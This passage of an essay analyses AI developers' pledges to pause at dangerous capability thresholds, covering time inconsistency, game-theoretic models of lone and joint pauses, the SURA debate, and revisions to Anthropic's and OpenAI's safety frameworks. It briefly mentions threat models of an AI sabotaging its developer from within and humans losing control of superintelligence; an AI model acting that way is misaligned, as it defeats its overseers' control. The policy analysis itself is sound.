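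Hubinger hoped that governments would turn the policies into binding limits, but so far they mostly haven't. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the framework need not include a pause. One reader who returned to Hubinger's post years later concluded that regulation had not followed the voluntary commitments, except perhaps in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Another thought that "pauses done right" roughly described RSPs enforced through international regulation, but was wrong for voluntary ones.

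A critic of Christiano's post had predicted an outcome worse than slow progress, in which developers would lobby for their own framework to become law and the public would feel safer without being safer. A law that requires a document but leaves its most important promise optional lends this worry some support. Even so, a published framework that a company must follow is more useful to outsiders than a voluntary one.

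Karnofsky argued in 2023 that if governments did little, including conditional pauses in industry standards would be a major benefit. Governments did do little, and Anthropic, which began the practice, then removed its general pause pledge, so it no longer provides this fallback.

### What Hubinger said in September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, by then head of alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence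 (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track to".

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, similarly wrote that researchers' methods could only nudge AIs towards better behaviour, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the same week. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without more robust alignment.

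Hubinger had already expressed this worry ten months earlier. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most current models to be fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. In his 2023 account, by the time models could take control, either researchers would understand them well enough or the companies would hold back under their policies until researchers did. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so his 2026 statement does not show that Anthropic has reached the point where models could take control. But its RSP no longer contains a general promise to stop if it gets there without a solution.

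## Why the reasons to break a pledge grow near the threshold

Even a sincere promise can fail because of what economists call time inconsistency, where a plan is best to announce now but no longer best to carry out when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain.

If people build on the flood plain anyway, the government does best to pay for dams. Suppose, with invented numbers, that living on the plain is worth 5 to residents, dams would cost taxpayers 8, and floods without dams would do 12 in damage. Compared with no houses, houses with dams leave society 3 worse off, and houses without dams leave it 7 worse off. The government announces that it will never build dams. If people believed this, they would stay away, since they would gain 5 and lose 12. But they can see that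 once the houses exist, the government will prefer a loss of 3 to a loss of 7, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

Kydland and Prescott point out that the government considers every future effect of its decision, so it is not being short-sighted. But by the time it decides about the dams, the houses are already there, and refusing to build the dams can't change that. The public learns from such episodes. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, notes that people may come to give official promises little weight if officials are free to break them.

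### Early benefits and a late cost

A company also gets much of the benefit of a pause pledge early, since regulators may decide that a stricter law can wait and worried researchers may agree to join. The burden comes later, at the research-automation threshold. By then the company has had years of light regulation and the researchers' work, and it keeps those benefits whether or not it pauses. Pausing can only prevent it from losing trust and staff that it still needs, and that loss is part of P, the penalty for breaking the pledge.

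Outsiders who foresee these growing reasons to break the pledge will trust it less from the start, which hurts the company too. A company that would gladly accept a future pause in exchange for lighter regulation today cannot make that deal unless it can bind itself to the pause.

In the earlier example, the company kept its pledge because the value it put on the risk its own pause would avoid (H = 6) plus the penalty for breaking the pledge (P = 8) exceeded its gain from continuing (G = 10). Suppose those were the values when the company made the pledge, but by the threshold G has risen to 30 and H has fallen to 3, while P is still 8. H + P is now 11, which is less than G, so the company continues. Only a penalty of 27 or more would stop it.

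G rises because automated research makes each month of lead worth more. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes this progress takes 18 months at full speed. Because better models speed up research, the first half takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A company that pauses for a month in the second half therefore gives up, on average, about five times as much progress as it would in the first.

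H falls if close rivals would carry on anyway. The H of 6 came from a total danger of 60, of which rivals would create 90% regardless. If the rivals have since caught up and would create 95% of it, H is 3. But the danger may also look greater near the threshold. If the company now rated it at 120, H would be back at 6, though the pledge would still fail.

P can rise or fall. A frightened public might punish a breach more severely. A company that breaks its pledge when its rivals have kept theirs also stands out, and its staff can leave for those rivals. But after other companies have broken or dropped their pledges, as Anthropic dropped its general one in February 2026, the next to do so probably loses less.

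### Temptation or new evidence

A company may also abandon a pledge because it has learned something. Time inconsistency doesn't require new information, since Kydland and Prescott's problem arises even when the government knows exactly what its actions will do and when. A company that discovers that its tests measure the wrong thing, or that a cheaper safeguard works, has a new reason to change its policy. But if it discovers that pausing would be expensive and that its rivals are close, it could mostly have predicted this when it made the promise.

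The direction of successive changes helps distinguish honest revision from temptation. A company that honestly follows the evidence cannot know beforehand which way it will point, so if it revises its policy several times, some of the revisions should make a pause more likely. If every revision makes a pause less likely, and the revisions come as the threshold approaches, temptation is the better explanation, though a single revision is much weaker evidence.

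It also helps if the company said in advance what evidence would change its mind, or if an outside body with the same evidence and nothing to gain would have made the same change. These checks matter because AI changes so quickly that a company can almost always point to some new fact to justify a change, and its leaders may sincerely believe that fact persuaded them.

### How long a leader can pause alone

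The assumption that a lone pause achieves little keeps H small. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin thinks OpenAI and Anthropic see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tests the assumption with two countries instead of two companies. The leader is six months ahead, the follower races at full speed, and computing power doubles every six months. These inputs are illustrative, and several come from another group's scenario.

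If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six. It advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas, which at first account for 81 per cent of its progress. As the gap closes there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. If that research runs at a steady speed, the catch-up time in months is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ,

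where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the follower's speed from copying divided by its speed from its own research at the moment the leader halts. With u = 4 and δ = 0.13, T is about 12 months, although the follower started only about six months behind.

In Gan's scenario, the leading country cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent if it pauses alone for 12 months and spends the time on safety research. If both countries pause for as long, the chance falls to 27 per cent, so the leader gets nearly all of that benefit by pausing alone. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, and one lasting 24 months lowers the chance to 7 per cent.

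These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger for both, for example by using its AI for defence. If the slower country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes too, even the 24-month joint pause leaves the chance at 79 per cent. The value of pausing, alone or together, therefore depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can protect everyone else.

Some ways of slowing down unilaterally could increase the global risk. Gan considers a rule, similar to a waiting period, that makes the leader do its research with a model from some months earlier. The rule lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75 to 68 per cent but raises the global risk from 80 to 87 per cent. It slows the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage.

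Companies have much less room to pause than Gan's leader. A follower that starts six months behind but has as much research capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even without copying. Leading companies may be much closer together than that. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for a pause. Even if copying doubled that time, as in Gan's main case, a rival would catch up in under two months. So the companies are probably right that a lone pause would directly gain them little time, though it might still persuade others to stop.

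### How a joint pause weakens

A joint pause also gives each country a reason to cheat. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that races secretly while the other pauses gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but inspections can lower the expected payoff from cheating. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country ends its pause and the cheater gets only 1. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the same as for honest pausing.

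A pause gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts, because both countries keep adding computer chips. A secret programme that starts later catches up sooner, so inspectors have less time to find it. More frequent inspections could make up for this, but they cost more. Joining is worthwhile only while each country's payoff, after paying for inspections, is at least 1, the payoff it would get from racing.

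| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Payoff from pausing, after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

In this example, the agreement can hold until month 18.9. If inspections cost half as much, it can hold until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it cannot start. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend it to month 25.5, because pausing together would then be safer and worth more to both. The dates depend on numbers Gan chose, so the more useful result is that the agreement weakens even though neither country's AI has improved.

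Fear of catastrophe can also weaken an agreement. The example uses fairly mild risks. If Gan instead uses the scenario's own 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing. Its threat to restart is then not believable, so no amount of inspection deters the follower from cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months, when safety research has made a race survivable enough.

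However, the temptation may be weaker than the example implies. Gan calculates that a follower cheating from the first day of a 36-month pause would overtake the halted leader but still finish second, because the leader's research would be so much faster once it restarted. Cheating would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself.

### The dispute over stopping alone

In November 2026, writers on AI risk argued over whether careful companies should stop even if others would not. The blogger Scott Alexander had attacked this idea in *Against SURA*. Alexander defines SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", as a call for safety-minded companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do, and for those companies' employees to resign.

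In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's argument before answering it. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. He thinks this will probably not happen, so people should also prepare for Plan C, in which the world has to get through without a pause. In his view, much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C, which goes better if the leading companies take alignment seriously. If those companies stopped and their most worried employees left, less careful developers would lead.

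Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander and argues that a company can take burdensome precautions only while it has a lead. The post, sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, also argues that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, so a pause now would waste the lead.

Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause is the best plan and that people should prepare for its failure, but thinks these two aims conflict less than Alexander believes. He argues that researchers who resign and explain why can make a global pause more likely, and that reasonable versions of SURA may help even without one. He also thinks that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop.

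Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects more to the reasoning behind Plan C. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik 2026) describes a plan in which careful companies race to widen their lead, pause among themselves just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, work on safety, and release their AI at the last moment before the others catch up. Buterin thinks this amounts to the cruder view that the good side must build dangerous AI first. Because racing works equally well for anyone, the plan also violates a principle Alexander once championed, that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as honest argument.

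*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length a reply in which Alexander repeats that the first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and the second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, Alexander argues, the better side should not surrender, just as Ukraine should not disarm alone in the middle of a war. Pace answers that the careful company is more like a militia that plans to overthrow a government before the drug cartels can, and that stopping the cartels would not make the militia's plan acceptable.

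Plan C needs companies to pause when they are closest to superintelligence, which is when G is likely to be highest. Alexander accepts that companies might fail to agree on a pause, but they might also agree to one and then break the agreement. Anyone who supports racing now because careful companies will pause later needs a reason to expect those companies to keep their word.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of stopping alone. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its capability research on terms that suit its own teams and moves the staff to alignment and products. The company resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. This answers much of Alexander's worry about losing the lead, because the company gives up only a limited part of it.

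### Remedies a company could use

Reputation is the simplest remedy. Patents, Kydland and Prescott's other everyday example, show where it can work. Once somebody has invented something, the public would gain if everyone could copy it, so the government is tempted to withdraw the patent it promised. But the government also wants the next inventor to believe its promises, which gives it a reason to keep this one. A company has a similar reason to keep its word as long as it expects to need people's trust later. Suppose a company that lost this trust would lose 2 a year for four years, which makes P = 8. If it expects automated research to put it so far ahead within a year that it no longer needs the trust, P is only 2. Reputation is therefore weakest at the threshold a company expects to be decisive.

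A company can start building a reputation now by making small promises and letting outsiders check them. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's promise that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate, since it would gain the world only 84 days over six generations of models. The promise has some value as a test of good faith because it applies to each new frontier model, but a company that keeps a promise requiring little sacrifice may still break one that requires much more.

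Delegation takes the decision away from whoever will be tempted. Kydland and Prescott showed that a government free to choose inflation as it goes along can end up with more inflation and no less unemployment, because people expect it. Many countries have since given control of interest rates to central banks that ministers cannot easily overrule. A developer could hand control of its chips to an outside body without waiting for a new law.

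A penalty set in advance can also work, but a fixed sum that seems large at first may be trivial by the time G has tripled. A penalty in company shares would keep up with G better. Suppose the company's owners put shares worth 9 in trust when they make the pledge, and lose them if the company breaks it. If the company's value triples along with G, the shares are worth 27 at the threshold. Together with an H of 3, that just matches a G of 30, even with no other penalty. Owners could arrange this today, though investors would probably object. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing in September to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, although Altman had said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale.

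Companies seem most comfortable with promises that depend on what their rivals do. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for all leading developers but, according to Häggström, will not adopt the longer period without guarantees that competitors will too. If a joint pause removed half of a danger of 60, H would be 30, which would equal the G of 30 without any penalty. But G might also rise, so the companies would need inspections, much as Gan's countries do. Antitrust law may also limit what competitors can promise one another.

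Conditional promises are harder to act on than they look. Irving points out that a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped or would stop, and that companies rarely act on such evidence. Each could wait indefinitely for the others to stop first.

Irving's own proposal avoids the wait, and a single company could adopt it now. Suppose a short trial pause means giving up a tenth of the full G, or 3. A penalty of 8 for refusing to start the trial would outweigh that loss, even if the trial itself removed no danger. The company would need to publish beforehand how long the trial would last and what would count as others following. Otherwise it could declare the trial a failure as soon as pausing became inconvenient.

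## How Anthropic's pause commitment was made, revised and withdrawn

Anthropic's general pause pledge lasted from 19 September 2023 to 24 February 2026. The company published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with notes on what had changed, and several employees publicly defended the last revision. Outsiders can therefore compare the reasons given for each revision with its timing.

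### The promise of 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet their safety requirements. A footnote defined scaling to include better algorithms as well as more computing power. Freezing the size of its training runs would therefore not have kept the promise if its researchers, or its AI, were still finding better ways to train.

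Anthropic also described how a pause would start. It would test for dangerous abilities every three months, and whenever a model's effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as extra chips) had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to give warning about a sixfold increase in effective computing power before a model became dangerous. If a test gave warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. If staff then decided that the test had been too cautious, they would have to write a new one and amend the policy before training resumed.

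Automated AI research did not yet have its own threshold. Anthropic mentioned it only in its early guesses about ASL-4, which included a model that would give a malicious AI programme a massive boost if stolen.

Anthropic expected its ASL-3 rules to be "difficult, binding constraints" and said it would manage its finances to be able to afford a pause. When judging how much danger a model added, it would not discount dangers that other companies' models already posed, because that could start a race to the bottom. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. Otherwise, the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's oversight body. Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental.

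Anthropic also advertised the pledge to governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on policies that the British government was encouraging, the company said that it was "unilaterally adopting" the RSP and that the promise to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable part.

### Revisions before the withdrawal

Anthropic tightened its policy in October 2024 with version 2.0, which added the policy's first threshold for AI research, set at models that could significantly advance AI development.

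The same revision loosened other rules. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer triggered stronger safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin, saying nobody could yet measure it with confidence. It disclosed at the time that it had missed the old interval by three days and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin. These lapses were small, and the company deserves credit for reporting them, but it responded to both partly by relaxing the rules it had missed.

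Version 2.0 also contained a much wider exception for competition. GovAI points out that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the American government for regulation. A company racing against less careful rivals could use this exception far more easily than one that was reserved for rogue states and imminent catastrophe.

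On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, Anthropic split the AI research threshold into two levels. Once a model reached the lower level, for entry-level research work, the company would have to write an "affirmative case" describing the main risks from models with the wrong goals and how it had reduced them. At the higher level, it would need much stronger security.

Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. It did so about two months before releasing its first model under ASL-3 safeguards, when it would soon have had to keep the promise. Keeping it would probably have taken little work, because the company had already written some of the higher thresholds. Its stated reason, that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, is also believable.

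Anthropic made its next change even closer to the time a rule applied. On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model, and it activated the standard the same month. The company argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that few employees could steal the model. For automated research, it worried about an AI sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft. These arguments are reasonable, but they would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made them well before it had to meet the standard.

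### What replaced the pledge

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower AI research threshold. But it said that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic abolished the threshold two weeks later.

That timing was probably not as bad as it looks, because crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case, not to pause, and it was already publishing a similar report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Only the higher levels had requirements that might have forced a pause, and the company's leaders thought models could reach those levels within two years.

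Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the main rules as follows.

| | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models without adequate safeguards | No training or release, unless the exception for competition applied | The company weighs the risks against the benefits and publishes its reasoning |
| Research-automation threshold | Two levels | One level, at which AI could fit two years of progress into one |
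| Duties at the threshold | An affirmative case at the lower level, much stronger security at the higher | Pursue published safety goals and report on them, with outside review |
| Protecting models from government-backed hackers | Required at higher levels, though never fully defined | Recommended for the whole industry |

Under the recommendations for the industry, a developer at the research-automation threshold should argue convincingly that neither hackers backed by powerful states nor malicious insiders, including its own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

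Anthropic did commit to keeping its ASL-3 protections and to publishing two new documents. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from the company's models, including any it uses internally for large-scale autonomous research. If the argument for continuing relies heavily on the risks that rivals create anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model past the research-automation threshold and omits so much that the public cannot judge its conclusions. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as "hard commitments". Separate clauses still require a delay in some situations that depend on competitors.

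Anthropic has met some of the goals early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months ahead of schedule. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports a newer goal, a policy framework on the pace of AI development. Non-binding goals can evidently lead to completed safety work, but Anthropic could meet all of these without giving up anything as valuable as training its next model.

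Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added a second way for AI to reach the threshold, by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which made the reports harder for management to control. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

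Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from 8 July, has a narrower research-automation threshold than version 3.1. Suppose AI had been progressing at 10 points a year and would have slowed to 5 without AI tools, but the tools kept it at 10. Under version 3.1, that could have counted as doubling the pace. Under version 3.4, progress would have to reach 20, because it must also be twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. AI could therefore account for half of the progress without reaching the threshold. Anthropic reasons that steady progress may stay steady, whereas the threshold should catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define.

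### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic gave three connected reasons when it announced version 3.0. First, its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, so it could not show other companies or governments clear evidence that a model had become dangerous. By the time a careful study finished, more powerful models were already available. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited, for example, the research institute RAND, which had judged security against the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible".

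Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It also added to the policy an argument that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

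Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone if it stopped training models, and he denied that the company was making a U-turn. Karnofsky went further and argued that unilateral commitments to pause had never been a good idea. He thought a lone pause in the political climate of early 2026 would make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its competitors. He did not rule out a lone pause in other circumstances, but he had little confidence that anyone could specify them in advance.

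In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected some people to be upset about the loss of an approach he called "binding ourselves to the mast", after Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky wrote that the RSP had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair description of the policy from October 2024. But the 2023 version had only the clause about extreme emergencies, and it ruled out using other companies' models as an excuse, which counts against his description.

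### What employees had told people

Oliver Habryka, a critic who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him in private more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance, so that it could not back out later. Some said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Version 3.0 of the RSP turned the requirement for that protection into a recommendation.

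*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, 2026) collects Habryka's account along with evidence that others can check. In 2023 a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pledge and accused the critic of not having read the policy. After the withdrawal, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that the company would never move them. His original words allow that reading, but few people would have inferred from such a rebuke that Anthropic might remove the lines.

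Drake Thomas's account is particularly useful because he works at Anthropic and prefers the new policy, so he had little to gain by agreeing with the critics. He wrote that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism. He acknowledged that the RSP had played some part in recruiting people who worried about safety. But he said that no version had explained exactly what a "commitment" meant, and that he knew of no secret understanding that the company would abandon the pledge.

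Karnofsky said in reply to similar complaints that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important decisions because of those promises. Hubinger's exchange and Thomas's admission provide some detail on who promised what, but there is much less evidence about how many people took jobs at Anthropic, invested in it or held back from demanding regulation because they believed it would pause.

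### A broken promise or an honest correction

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke an important promise even if it was right to abandon the policy. He says that people relied on the pledge and that breaking it makes future agreements among developers and governments harder. He compares this with an earlier case in which, he says, Anthropic knew people believed it would avoid advancing the frontier of AI capabilities and did not correct them. He also points out that the exception in version 2.0 applied when a rival was creating a serious danger and Anthropic would add little to it, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to be the first to cross a threshold.

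He nevertheless thanks the company for announcing the change before it needed to use its new freedom. Habryka, too, thinks the old RSP was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should still hold the company to account for making the promise. Critics and defenders of the change disagree less about what Anthropic should have done in 2026 than about what it owed the people who had believed it.

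Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to continue development in almost any circumstances, and he has promised to say he was wrong if it makes a long and costly pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports a delay to a release, which is shorter and narrower than the pause Mowshowitz describes.

GovAI's researchers also reacted badly at first but became more positive. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they noted that Anthropic had not reduced any protection then in place. They thought the company could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use its exception when the time came, or drop the pledge openly. They preferred the last option because relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it was not.

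GovAI's researchers still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since disclosing such risks in a report would provoke less reaction than breaking a pledge. Chris Painter of METR similarly worried that danger might now grow gradually, without any single moment that caused alarm. GovAI's researchers also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They suggested binding promises that Anthropic could still have kept, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it released models above a certain level.

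### Temptation or learning

Several facts suggest that Anthropic was learning from experience. It could not have known in 2023 how hard its thresholds would be to measure until it tried. According to Thomas, discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025, more than a year before the withdrawal, so the withdrawal was not a last-minute attempt to avoid a pause. Some revisions also made the policy stricter, adding thresholds for AI research and biological weapons and later giving the Trust more power.

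The early discussions also count against Anthropic. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place, and version 2.2 repeated this. So for more than a year, staff could read proposals to replace a promise that Anthropic was still presenting to the public as firm.

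The changes also look more like a response to temptation when one considers their timing as well as how many were stricter or looser. Most of the thresholds Anthropic added concerned abilities that its models did not yet have. It relaxed the rule on insiders in the month it had to comply, and removed the lower research threshold when it could barely show that its latest model was below it.

Most of Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause were not new. Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the first RSP that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would help by then. The 2023 policy also discussed competition from reckless rivals. The new development was that governments had not provided the help. Anthropic could have made the pledge conditional on that help from the start, but it presented the pledge as unilateral.

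An ambiguous test does not by itself justify removing a pause, either. A company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous has a reason to stop sooner, and Anthropic had applied that caution when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Karnofsky answers that a pause based on weak evidence would persuade nobody else to stop, so it would achieve less than the company had hoped. His point has merit, but it matters so much only because a lone pause would be expensive and rivals would continue.

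Learning therefore explains much of the rewriting of tests and safeguards, but the withdrawal of the pause is better explained by time inconsistency, because the company had foreseen the main obstacles and they weighed more heavily as the higher thresholds came closer. This could have happened without anyone at Anthropic acting in bad faith. Its leaders may sincerely have believed in 2023 that governments would act, and in 2026 that stopping alone would do harm.

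### Whether open revision keeps faith

Anthropic had reserved the right to amend the RSP, and it published the new version and its reasons for the change. Thomas argues on similar grounds that the company has always abided by its published policies. If the promise was only to follow whatever version was in force, Anthropic kept it.

But Anthropic had also told readers to expect incremental changes, and its employees had encouraged them to believe the commitment was firmer than that. Removing the central promise was not an incremental change, and no emergency of the kind described in 2023 had occurred. Anthropic followed its procedure for amendments, but it let down people who had reasonably taken the pledge as a limit on what it would do.

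Such a breach does less harm when it is open, because people who relied on the promise can respond. Employees can leave, and lawmakers can stop counting on voluntary restraint. But they need time to do so, and version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. If the company had given a year's notice, its pause commitment would have remained in force until February 2027, including in September 2026, when Amodei wrote that AI was starting to build its successors.

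## How much discretion the wording leaves

Anthropic's withdrawal left OpenAI with the most explicit promise to halt at automated AI research. If a model reaches the Critical level for AI self-improvement, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

### What would make OpenAI stop

A model can reach that level by working as a superhuman research scientist. It can also do so by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time.

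The second test would stop OpenAI only after it had built about three new generations of models if "several months" means three, or about six if it means six. The first test could apply much sooner, but OpenAI does not define "superhuman", so it is unclear whether the test covers a model that designs experiments better than any person but is poor at choosing which questions to study.

The wording also leaves unclear what has to stop. "Further development" could mean work on the model that crossed the line, work on any stronger model, or AI research in general. The literal wording ends the halt once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which it could do before building them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* commits the company to building sufficient safeguards before it deploys very capable models, but a company can develop a model for months without deploying it.

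*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on this version, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The sections on safeguards also do not state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, so the commentary concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI has used the Critical level once, for Astra's hacking abilities. It paused some of the work in early August 2026, before it was sure Astra had those abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* says only that the company could not rule them out. The evidence was still preliminary on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, so the company chose caution in a doubtful case. It also accepted the computing overhead of its new monitoring, which Constantin puts at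 about 20 per cent.

OpenAI therefore does act on its Critical level. But when it set out the safeguards for Astra's release on 1 September, it already knew which model had to meet them. It could likewise wait to define the safeguards for automated research until it knows which model must meet them.

OpenAI can also lower its requirements in response to a competitor. In an April 2025 post, quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

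These conditions are stricter than most companies' exit clauses, but the announcement is the only one outsiders can easily check. Being more protective than a rival is also easy if the rival has almost no safeguards. The post does not mention halts, but a halt that lasts until safeguards meet a standard will be shorter if OpenAI lowers the standard.

### When Anthropic would delay

An appendix on competitors in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the research-automation threshold.

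In the first situation, Anthropic has or will imminently have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can already make that argument. Anthropic must then at least match their precautions, and delay until it does.

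Neither clause covers what is probably the most likely case, a close race in which some companies are careful and others are not. If Anthropic has two careful rivals and one careless one just behind it, it has no significant lead and its rivals are not all safe, so neither clause requires it to delay. A further clause commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay in the meantime. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves it free to decide against a pause.

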